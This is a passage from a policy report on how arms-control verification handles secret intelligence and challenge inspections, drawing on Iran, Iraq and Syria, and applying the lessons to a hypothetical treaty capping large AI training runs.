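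Agreement among ten governments is weaker evidence if some of them got their information from each other, as allied intelligence agencies often do. Iran's confirmation of some names was also weak evidence, because a competent forger would use real names and dates. In 2012 an article for the Carnegie Endowment warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer seriously if it did not vet such outside material rigorously.

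The Agency's own checks were more valuable. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that Iran had by then confirmed much of the information about the structure of the relevant organisations. Inspectors visited two workshops described in the alleged studies and found that they matched the descriptions. They also corrected some earlier claims, finding that an explosives experiment had taken place at a site called "Marivan", not in the region of that name, and that one sign of work on neutron sources was weaker than they had thought. The process for making green salt was technically flawed and worse than the one Iran already used in its declared programme, which might indicate forgery or just poor engineering.

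At the Parchin military complex, the Agency suspected that a building had contained a large steel chamber for explosives tests. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Samples from the building contained no trace of such chemicals, and new satellite images provided evidence that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000. But the cylinder was no longer in the building, and Iran had done so much construction and earth-moving at the site since 2012 that the Agency could not properly verify the building's past use.

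The Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on activities relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003 and had continued some of them later. It found that these activities had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and certain technical skills. It did so without declaring the alleged studies authentic. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* made the opposite complaint to Iran's, that for most of the 12 disputed issues the Agency had only repeated its 2011 evidence and left its account incomplete.

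In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took what Israel described as Iran's nuclear archive, about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it on 30 April, and Iran called it fake. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 conclusions. Unlike the alleged studies, the archive included paper documents that experts could examine, but Israel had held them for three months and chose which ones to show.

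In September 2018 Netanyahu named another Tehran warehouse, at Turquzabad, as a store for nuclear equipment and material. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. In May 2025 the Agency concluded that Iran had used the site to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from its old programme. Nobody had to trust Israel to accept this, because it had only told the inspectors where to look. The Board's first finding of noncompliance against Iran, in September 2005, rested on undeclared nuclear work that inspectors had confirmed by 2003, not on secret documents.

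### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, went further and collected intelligence itself. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, an interview with Scoblic (1999), UNSCOM's last chairman, Richard Butler, said it received help from some 40 states, including Russia and France. A senior Iraqi defector, Hussein Kamel, had revealed that the units protecting Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons material. *Time* reported that an American inspector, Scott Ritter, therefore persuaded Israel to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks to listen to these units.

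The United States later installed equipment to intercept the units' coded radio messages. In January 1999 it confirmed this and said that UNSCOM had asked for the help. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy the information about disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information from the operation had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. According to a Boston Globe article republished by the Global Policy Forum, Ritter said that the United States had taken over the system and was sending nothing back, but Butler denied this.

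A second operation had no such justification. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that they had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM did not know about the interception, which had nothing to do with its search for banned weapons, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

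Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, wrote that officials and diplomats thought the January reports had made the inspections less likely to survive, and that some feared for other UN disarmament work. Iraq had stopped the inspections five months before the reports, and the Security Council was already divided, so spying did not end UNSCOM by itself. But Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and now its supporters could point to a case in which the accusation was at least partly true.

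A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, adopted this rule. The rule can help only to a limited extent. Butler knew that some UNSCOM staff were reporting to their home governments, and said that none of them were Americans.

UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, wanted "only one-way traffic", in which intelligence agencies gave inspectors tips and got nothing in return, according to *Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004). He also insisted on analysing the tips critically, though one had led inspectors to documents, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, thought a complete ban on inspectors giving information in return would be a mistake. Inspectors who found a suspicious machine, for example, had routinely asked the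 country that supplied it for more information.

Inspectors under an AI agreement would face this problem whenever they found undeclared chips, because the manufacturer and its government may be the only ones who can trace them. A sensible compromise would let inspectors send out the chips' serial numbers but not the building's floor plan or the names of its staff. The host could watch them send the numbers, and its technicians could open and examine any monitoring device before inspectors installed it.

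### Rules for secret evidence

Suppose an informer in an AI laboratory copies the log of a training run that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times a treaty's cap, and took place in a building that the laboratory's government never declared. Another government obtains the log and wants the treaty's council to act.

The secretariat would first look for evidence that did not depend on the informer. It could buy satellite images, check the building's electricity supply and ask for an inspection. If inspectors found 10,000 undeclared chips, the council could find a breach of the duty to declare them without relying on the log. The run itself would be harder to prove, because the operator could have deleted the records and any saved models before the inspectors arrived, and the council might then have to leave that accusation open.

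Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could use confidential information to find new evidence, but they could not use the original information at trial unless the accused had seen it. An AI council could similarly let secret intelligence justify an inspection but not a finding. The council would then be unable to establish some real breaches, which people who fear a catastrophe from a single training run may find unacceptable. Without this limit, though, it could find a state in breach on evidence the state could not answer.

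A summary would give the accused government some means of responding. For the leaked log, it could include the building's location, the approximate dates and the rough size of the run, which the government could answer with its own records or an innocent explanation. Precise details could expose the informer. If only six people ever saw a total of 3.07 × 10²⁵, quoting it would almost identify the informer, whereas "about three times the cap" would not. The secretariat should probably write the summary, since the agency that owns the secret will usually prefer to say less.

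A panel of security-cleared experts from several states could examine the full log and question the agency that supplied it. Iran asked for something similar. The panel would need people who understand training logs, ideally including some from countries allied with neither side, and they could read the material at the agency's offices without taking copies. Governments might still refuse to show the panel their best intelligence, and Butler's experience suggests that some experts would report what they saw to their own governments.

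The treaty could also require provenance records, in which the supplying government states when and in what form it obtained the file, who has handled it since, and what they removed. The government would also have to tell the secretariat, at least in confidence, whether it knows of reports from other governments that came from the same informer.

Digital evidence is easy to forge, but it also allows tests that paper does not. If developers had to submit hashes of their logs during training, the secretariat could calculate the hash of a leaked log and check it against those submitted. A match would show that the leaked log was an exact copy of one the developer had hashed, regardless of who stole it. This would help when a developer's logs contradicted what it had told inspectors, but not when it had hidden a whole training run, because it would never have submitted hashes for that run.

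For a secret training run, stolen copies of the model from different points in its training would be better evidence. Experts could repeat short stretches of the training and check that each copy led to the next. To fake a long series of such copies, a forger would probably have to do much of the training. But the test would show only that somebody trained the model. A rival government with enough chips could have done it, so the council would still need evidence linking the run to the building.

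Writers on AI governance have paid much less attention to these procedures than to chips and sensors. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, though, provides for a division of its secretariat to receive and protect intelligence from member states and use it to support challenge inspections.

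## How do challenge inspections work?

In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty names a site where it suspects another party of a breach, and international inspectors visit it at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, has the most detailed rules for these inspections. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the procedure the convention's most significant feature, but no member has ever used it.

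### From the request to the report

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party can request an inspection of any place on another party's territory, declared or not. The accuser should, if possible, ask for an explanation first, but the accuser does not have to. If asked, the accused must respond within ten days. The accuser sends the inspection request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the secretariat. The secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection itself.

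The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused have no vote. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the convention, sets most of the other time limits.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Council may stop the inspection | 12 hours after it receives the request |
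| The host learns which site the inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they reach the point of entry |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country |
| The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| The host lets them inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspectors finish | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
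| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to base |
| The host receives a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection ends |
| The inspectors submit the final report | 30 days after the inspection ends |

A host can therefore know which site the inspectors want to enter five days before it has to let them in. For most of the chemical plants it has already declared, the host must give inspectors access within 27 hours of their arrival.

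Nobody from the accuser's country or the host's may be on the inspection team, though the accuser can send an observer if the host agrees. The accuser draws the perimeter, which must be at least 10 metres outside any building. The host may propose a different perimeter, which must enclose all of the original, and can negotiate over it with the inspectors at the site for up to 72 hours. If they fail to agree, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the inspectors keep their right of access to the area inside the original one.

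Meanwhile the inspectors secure the site, mostly by watching its exits. They photograph and log departing vehicles, may check their cargo, and may take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They are not allowed to search people or private cars.

Once inside, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the team will see. This process, called managed access, lets inspectors answer a specific question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering them all. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that whatever it hid is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector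 look in from the doorway.

The final report gives the inspectors' findings of fact and assesses how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost. Both states can take part in this review. A finding of breach needs the Council's usual two-thirds majority, so 14 states friendly to the accused can block one, although they cannot block the inspection itself.

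### Two voting rules

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires a vote to approve an inspection, rather than a vote to block one. At least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to vote in favour of an on-site inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). China had wanted a two-thirds majority, and 30 was a compromise.

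The suspected state would have 72 hours to explain itself, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains that speed matters because aftershocks fade and some of the radioactive substances that would prove a nuclear explosion decay quickly. The team could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, or 130 with an extension.

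A request for an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network or on other technical information, such as satellite images, that a state obtained lawfully. An informer's report would not be enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can base its request on "all appropriate information". An AI treaty would probably need that broader rule, because the first sign of a secret training run may well be a report from an engineer.

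The two voting rules affect a bloc of states very differently. The figures below assume that neither the accuser nor the accused has a seat.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes required | 31 to stop an inspection | 30 to start one |
| Smallest group that can prevent an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Smallest group that can guarantee one | 11 | 30 |

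An accused state with 12 reliable allies on the council would have to persuade 19 of the other 29 members to vote against the inspection under the chemical rule. Under the test-ban rule, it would need only 10 of the other 39 to abstain or stay away. Governments that abstain to avoid offending anyone therefore help the accuser under the chemical rule and the accused under the test-ban rule. If each council split into equal thirds for, against and abstaining, the chemical inspection would go ahead because the objectors would be 17 votes short of blocking it, while the nuclear inspection would be 13 votes short of approval.

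When the accuser and the accused both have seats, neither can vote, but the number of votes required stays the same. Nine states can then guarantee a chemical inspection, and 20 can prevent a nuclear one. Western states hold 10 of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Council, so if one of them accused a non-Western Council member, the other nine could ensure the inspection went ahead by not voting.

The chemical rule also lets more groundless requests through. Those requests are tolerable if managed access protects an innocent host's secrets. An inspection also burdens the host much less than a false finding would. The chemical rule looks better for an AI cap because a large training run can finish in about a month, and it may end before a state can collect 30 votes for an inspection.

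### Investigations without a council

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without a vote by any council. The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General this role in 1987, after the missions to Iran, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. Any UN member can report an attack. The Secretary-General decides whether to investigate and picks a team from a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures for suspected breaches grew out of this Secretary-General's Mechanism.

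The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism matters most where no treaty body can act, as with biological weapons. In 2013 the Secretary-General also used it to send a team to Syria, which had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Mechanism covers only the use of weapons, not their production or storage, and the experts need the consent of the country they want to enter. In September 1988 Iraq refused an investigation of reported gas attacks on its Kurdish population.

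A similar arrangement for AI might work when a country has been harmed, for example by an AI-assisted cyberattack, and wants outsiders to examine its computers. It would help little against a secret training run, because the suspected government would have to consent.

### Why has nobody asked for one?

In July 2025 the OPCW confirmed that no party had requested a challenge inspection, or the related investigation of alleged use, since 1997. No request has become public since that statement, although governments have had reason to make one.

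The United States determined in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions that June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. Sudan set up its own committee to investigate. In July 2026 the State Department objected that this could not replace an independent OPCW inspection, and Sudan replied that the Americans had ignored its invitation to send experts, according to the Sudan Tribune (2026). The Washington Post later described documents and videos that pointed to a secret stock of chlorine weapons. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in the Chinese-language *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that by 23 November several parties had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, and the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had offered technical help.

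Challenge inspections are meant for cases like a hidden stockpile, and the United States could have requested one at any time during this dispute. Sudan could hardly have stopped it. Sudan keeps its seat on the Council until May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), but it would have had no vote on the request.

One of four common explanations for why governments do not request challenge inspections is that the threat of inspection deters cheating, so there is nothing to inspect. This may be true of large secret arsenals, since a government that knows inspectors could arrive anywhere within days has a reason not to build one. But it cannot explain why governments that publicly accuse others of cheating still do not request an inspection.

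Fear of retaliation explains more of the reluctance to request inspections. The United States has accused Iran of violating the convention for many years without requesting an inspection, and Iran could have responded to a request by naming an American defence laboratory. Cuba has also accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay without requesting an inspection. But many of the convention's members have no military laboratories or advanced chemical firms to protect, and they have never requested one either.

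An accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure of a breach, and five days' notice gives a guilty host an even chance of removing the evidence. A clean inspection should then lower the probability of a breach only to about 43 per cent. The host will still say the inspection cleared it, and many governments will agree. Something similar happened to the United States in 1999, when its experts visited a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and found an empty tunnel.

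Finally, states have easier alternatives to a challenge inspection. The OPCW has sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, among others. After a poisoning or an attack, the country where it happened can invite the experts in, so nobody has to force a suspected country to open its facilities. A government can also publish its own finding, as the United States did with Sudan. Ukraine, which accuses Russia of using chemical weapons on the battlefield, asked the OPCW in July 2025 to set up a new investigative mechanism, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. It did not request an inspection of a Russian factory, which makes sense because samples and casualties on Ukraine's side of the front are better evidence of battlefield use than a factory inspection would be.

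No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably mainly because states have alternatives and fear that inspectors would find nothing, and because major powers also worry about retaliation. States are also reluctant because the first request would now look like an extraordinary escalation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. The strikes came a week after the attack that prompted them. Under the convention's deadlines, inspectors could have been inside a suspected site in about the same time if Syria had obeyed the rules.

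The practical arrangements are also incomplete. As of May 2025, 51 parties had not named a point of entry for inspectors, even though most of the deadlines are counted from the inspectors' arrival there. For 107 parties, the OPCW had no record of which radio frequencies its teams could use.

An AI treaty would offer fewer alternatives to challenge inspections, because a secret training run has no victim who can invite inspectors in. Retaliatory inspections would be a greater concern, since the United States and China would be each other's main suspects and both have many data centres to protect. One remedy is an annual inspection quota like New START's, under which a visit did not imply an accusation.

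### At the door of a data centre

Suppose an AI treaty copied the chemical rules word for word, and inspectors wanted to see a building where a state was suspected of training a 200-billion-parameter model above a cap. The building holds 10,000 H100 chips in 1,250 servers, each weighing about 130 kg. The operator could try to remove all 160 tonnes during the five days, but the lorries would be easy to spot from above, and the cooling towers and electrical substation would remain.

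The data would be much easier to remove. A saved copy of such a model, with everything needed to resume training, takes up roughly 3 terabytes. A hundred copies fit on 15 large hard drives, which an employee could take home in a private car that the inspectors had no right to search. The operator could also send the copies out over a cable, since the chemical weapons rules for monitoring exits cover only vehicles. Nobody has to start recording the vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, at least a day after the host learned which site they would inspect. By the time the inspectors got inside, the chips could be serving ordinary customers.

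An AI treaty would therefore need to require operators to preserve evidence long before any inspection. It could require them to keep job logs and some saved models for a year, and to send hashes of these files to the secretariat every day. If a file went missing within that year, its hash would prove that the operator had broken this duty. Much other evidence is held outside the site and is harder to destroy, including the power company's meter readings, the chip dealer's invoices and satellite images of the site.

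Inspectors should also wait far less than 108 hours for access. The convention's 27-hour limit for declared plants suggests that governments can accept faster access when they have prepared for it. Inspectors might reach the perimeter within a day and have the right to measure the building's electricity use and the volume of data leaving it as soon as they arrive.

Once inside, inspectors should first ask the operator to stop deleting anything and to let them seal the storage. They don't need to switch off the chips, which would cost about $1.7 million over 84 hours at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Their other early requests could involve a good deal that the host needs to protect.

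| What inspectors would ask for | What the host could reasonably hide |
|---|---|
| A count of the chips, with serial numbers from a random sample | The layout of unrelated rooms |
| A year of electricity records and a live reading | The power use of other buildings |
| Logs showing when each job ran and on how many chips | The names of customers and projects |
| Hashes of the logs and saved models | The files themselves, except for samples tested on guarded machines |
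| The amount of data sent out since the host was notified | The content of that data |
| Private interviews with engineers and technicians | Training methods that do not affect the count of operations |

Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access into an AI agreement would be a serious mistake. They let a host cover computers, log off and turn off data displays. This is reasonable in a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes and the soil, but in a data centre it would hide nearly everything the inspectors came to see. The convention's rule on chemical samples is a better model, because it lets the host limit an analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. The AI equivalent would be a test, run on machines that both sides guard, that shows only whether a model's training exceeded the cap.

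Random selection would transfer well too. If one server in 20 were doing undeclared work, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such server about 95 per cent of the time. But this works only if the operator cannot change what the selected servers are doing after it learns which ones they are.

### What a refusal should count for

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but a 1998 American law lets the President refuse one that may threaten national security. Other governments would probably claim a similar right for their military data centres, even if an AI treaty did not allow it.

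A council could treat an outright refusal of an inspection as a breach in itself, much as the IAEA's Board did in 1993 when North Korea refused a special inspection. But if a treaty made refusal a less serious breach than the suspected violation, a guilty state would have an incentive to refuse.

A refusal is stronger evidence about the training run itself when innocent states seldom refuse. In the earlier case, a single alarm put the probability of a breach at 49 per cent. Suppose that guilty states refuse inspections 60 per cent of the time. If innocent states refuse 20 per cent of the time, because they fear for their secrets, a refusal raises the probability to about 74 per cent. If good managed access eases that fear and only 10 per cent of them refuse, the probability rises to 85 per cent. At a military site, where perhaps 90 per cent of guilty states and 70 per cent of innocent ones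 would refuse, it rises only to 55 per cent. These rates are guesses, but they show that protecting the host's secrets also makes a refusal better evidence.

Most hosts would probably let the inspectors in and then obstruct them rather than refuse outright. They might cover important racks, claim to have lost passwords, or say that the only engineer who understands the logs is away. Owners could also demand a court warrant, and the convention allows for constitutional limits on searches. The inspectors should record each restriction, the reason for it and what the host offered instead. If the host offered a workable substitute, such as a test on guarded machines, the council should not count the restriction against it. If the host offered none, the council should hold it responsible for the unanswered question and require an answer by a fixed date.

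## How were the findings on chemical weapons in Syria made and disputed?

Because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, investigators examined the chemical attacks of the Syrian civil war under other arrangements, most of which governments created during the war. Of the four bodies that took part, two could decide only whether chemical weapons had been used, and the other two could name who had used them.

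### From the UN mission to the Investigation and Identification Team

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, reached the area within a week. In September it reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had used the sarin, but it published the rockets' dimensions and, for some of them, the direction of flight. Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons, trajectories and scale of the attack pointed to government forces, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the opposition.

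Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and its declared chemicals left the country in 2014. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. The convention lets a state keep chlorine to purify water but not use it as a weapon. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether such attacks had happened. According to VOA, the mission had no mandate to assign blame.

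The Security Council filled that gap in August 2015, when it unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the jihadist group Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on opposition sources. Russia vetoed the Mechanism's renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, and twice more in November, after which the Mechanism closed.

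Western governments took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. Decisions there need two-thirds of those voting, and in June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could authorise this, while the majority relied on the Conference's power under the convention to review compliance. Russia has never accepted the decision, and in 2022 it cited the same objection when it declined to give the new investigators any evidence.

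The resulting Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019. It could investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely, and for which the Mechanism had not already identified who used the weapons. It could not formally find Syria in breach because, as its coordinator explained, such findings belong to the OPCW's member states (OPCW, 2023).

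### How the Team identified the air force

The first report, OPCW (2020), covered three attacks within a week on the rebel-held town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Jets from Shayrat airbase dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and on 25 March a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital. The attacks affected at least 106 people, according to figures from the report quoted by Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics.

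The IIT interviewed witnesses, examined flight data and analysed the sarin. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that one chemical component matched the sarin to the government's own production. That match alone would not rule out rebels using stolen sarin, but the rebels had no jets to drop it from. Rappler reported that the IIT could not identify the precise chain of command.

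In April 2021 the IIT concluded that a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib on 4 February 2018, affecting 12 people. The evidence included witness accounts, samples, munition remnants and a model of how the gas had spread. Three years later the IIT attributed a mustard gas attack in the town of Marea to Islamic State rather than to the government.

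The fifth report, on the chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, explains how the IIT traced a helicopter to an airbase. According to the OPCW, one expert estimated from the damage to the cylinder that it had hit the ground at 120 metres a second. Another calculated that, to reach that speed, it must have been dropped from a helicopter at more than 550 metres or from a plane flying unusually slowly below 150 metres. The IIT thought the use of a plane highly implausible, and 22 witnesses had described a helicopter.

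It then considered 13 airbases within range. It ruled out six because they were held by rebels, who were not known to have flown any crewed aircraft, and a seventh because it was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter at only four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five people who had been watching for aircraft, pointed to Hama, the nearest of the four.

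In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the IIT the flight records from Hama for that day, which showed no matching take-off. Experts advised that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but the missing entry still counts slightly against the finding, because the records would also lack an entry if no helicopter had flown. The cylinder's design is better evidence for the finding. It was the first known to have a metal cradle with three fins, which later became standard in the government's chlorine attacks. Anyone staging an attack to incriminate the government would more likely have copied a design it was already using.

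In July 2020, after the first report, member states on the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and related facilities. The decision received 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the Conference of member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

### The dispute over Douma

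On 7 April 2018, during the government's final assault on Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus, 43 people died in an apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the building's rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the concrete. Another lay on a bed in an empty building nearby, across the room from a hole in the ceiling. The United States, Britain and France responded to the attack with air strikes that month.

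The Fact-Finding Mission reached the two buildings 14 and 18 days after the attack, when Russian military police were already guarding them. Its report noted evidence of tampering, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It found no trace of a nerve agent.

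Two OPCW inspectors disputed the findings. Ian Henderson, an engineer, wrote in an internal assessment, leaked in May 2019, that both cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, complained in June 2018 that a redrafted interim report misrepresented the evidence. The samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, in some cases a few parts per billion, and Whelan thought sources such as household bleach might explain them. WikiLeaks published his complaint and, later, the minutes of a meeting at which toxicologists had told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

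The OPCW commissioned an inquiry, which reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. It found that Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had lacked much of the evidence, and that Whelan had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. Henderson disputed this account of his role. The inquiry examined only the leaks and did not assess the chemistry or the engineering, so it could not settle who was right about the cylinders.

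In OPCW (2023), the IIT addressed the technical questions. It consulted ballistics experts and a toxicologist who had not worked on the case before, and it reviewed Henderson's assessment, which he had supplied. It concluded that a Syrian helicopter from Dumayr airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders.

It also examined which chemical compounds were present and in what amounts. Chlorine gas and bleach can both attach up to three chlorine atoms to phenols, a group of compounds found in concrete and wood. Attaching a fourth takes concentrated chlorine gas. The four-chlorine compound was present in the room under the rooftop cylinder, while concrete from the street outside contained only compounds with one or two chlorine atoms. A pesticide can also contain the four-chlorine compound, but its main ingredient was absent. Conifer wood from both buildings contained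 another pair of compounds that chlorine gas produces, through a reaction few scientists knew about in 2018. Someone faking the evidence with bleach would have had to reproduce all of these results without knowing which objects the inspectors would sample.

One weakness is that an outside party supplied the concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and the OPCW had to reconstruct who had handled it. But a pillow cover and paint flakes that the Fact-Finding Mission itself had collected in the other building contained the same four-chlorine compound.

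The IIT also tested whether somebody could have dropped the bedroom cylinder from a neighbouring building. The tallest stood 16 metres above the hole, and an object that falls 16 metres reaches

√(2 × 9.8 × 16) ≈ 18 metres a second

Simulations suggested that the cylinder had to hit the roof at 50 metres a second or more to break through, and replicas dropped from 16 metres did not get through. These results do not rule out that someone carried the cylinder to a hole that a shell had already made. But the IIT's ballistics expert found that explosives did not explain the damage to either building, and its munitions specialists thought that the damage to the cylinders was inconsistent with placing them by hand.

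The explanation is least satisfying for the cylinder in the bedroom, which would have had to bounce from the floor onto the bed. The experts considered this possible. Nobody died in that building, so doubts about how the cylinder reached the bed do little to weaken the finding on the deaths.

The new toxicologist reviewed anonymised accounts from 55 people and concluded that they were consistent with a rapid release of concentrated chlorine. Computer models suggested that the gas had cut off escape from the third floor in about 20 seconds and from the second in about a minute, which helps to explain why so many people died on the stairs and upper floors. Chlorine is heavier than air, so people in Syria had learned to go upstairs during a chemical attack, which in this building took them towards the cylinder.

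Critics still reject the conclusion, among them Russia and the Berlin Group 21, whose members include José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. They say the OPCW has never properly answered the toxicologists of 2018 or given the dissenting inspectors a fair scientific hearing. The complaint about openness has some merit, because three engineering reports that the Fact-Finding Mission commissioned are still not public. On the substance, the dissenters had a stronger case in 2018, when there was less evidence, than they have had since 2023. The later results can be explained without a chlorine attack only if someone faked the chemical traces in two buildings, the holes and the damage to the cylinders, and the IIT found no evidence that anyone did.

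### What investigators have learned since Assad fell

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The new government promised the OPCW full access, and an IIT member entered the country for the first time in February 2025. The OPCW has kept staff in Damascus since October 2025, except for a few weeks in spring 2026 when fighting in the region forced them to leave.

The discoveries have most clearly confirmed that Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete. The OPCW had doubted the declaration for years. In 2016 its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called many of Syria's answers "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab (2025). OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that former members of the weapons programme have now told inspectors more about what the government left out. Syria had declared 26 sites, but according to OPCW's *Progress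 in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 others may have played a part. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of them and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Samples from buried barrels also contained two chemical warfare agents.

Syria's representative at the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, put the number of bombs and rockets at more than 70. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) reports that searchers also found ingredients for sarin, including hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used to make it, and that Syria arrested 18 suspects. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, argues that the hexamine and the types of bomb link the programme to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah. This evidence makes it harder to claim that only rebels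 had such weapons, but it cannot show who flew a particular mission.

Syria's new rulers fought Assad and have reason to incriminate him, so it matters that OPCW inspectors took part in the searches and independent laboratories have tested samples. Custody of the evidence is still imperfect. In January 2026, Syria opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

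Less has emerged about Douma. Soon after Assad's fall, medical staff who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that Syrian officials had pressured them to deny a chemical attack. Their account fits the IIT's report of threats against witnesses and weakens the denials that hospital staff gave in 2018, but it does not address the engineering dispute. Russia has not changed its position. In a 2026 letter to the OPCW, it accused Britain of planning to destroy evidence of Western involvement and to fabricate evidence against Russia.

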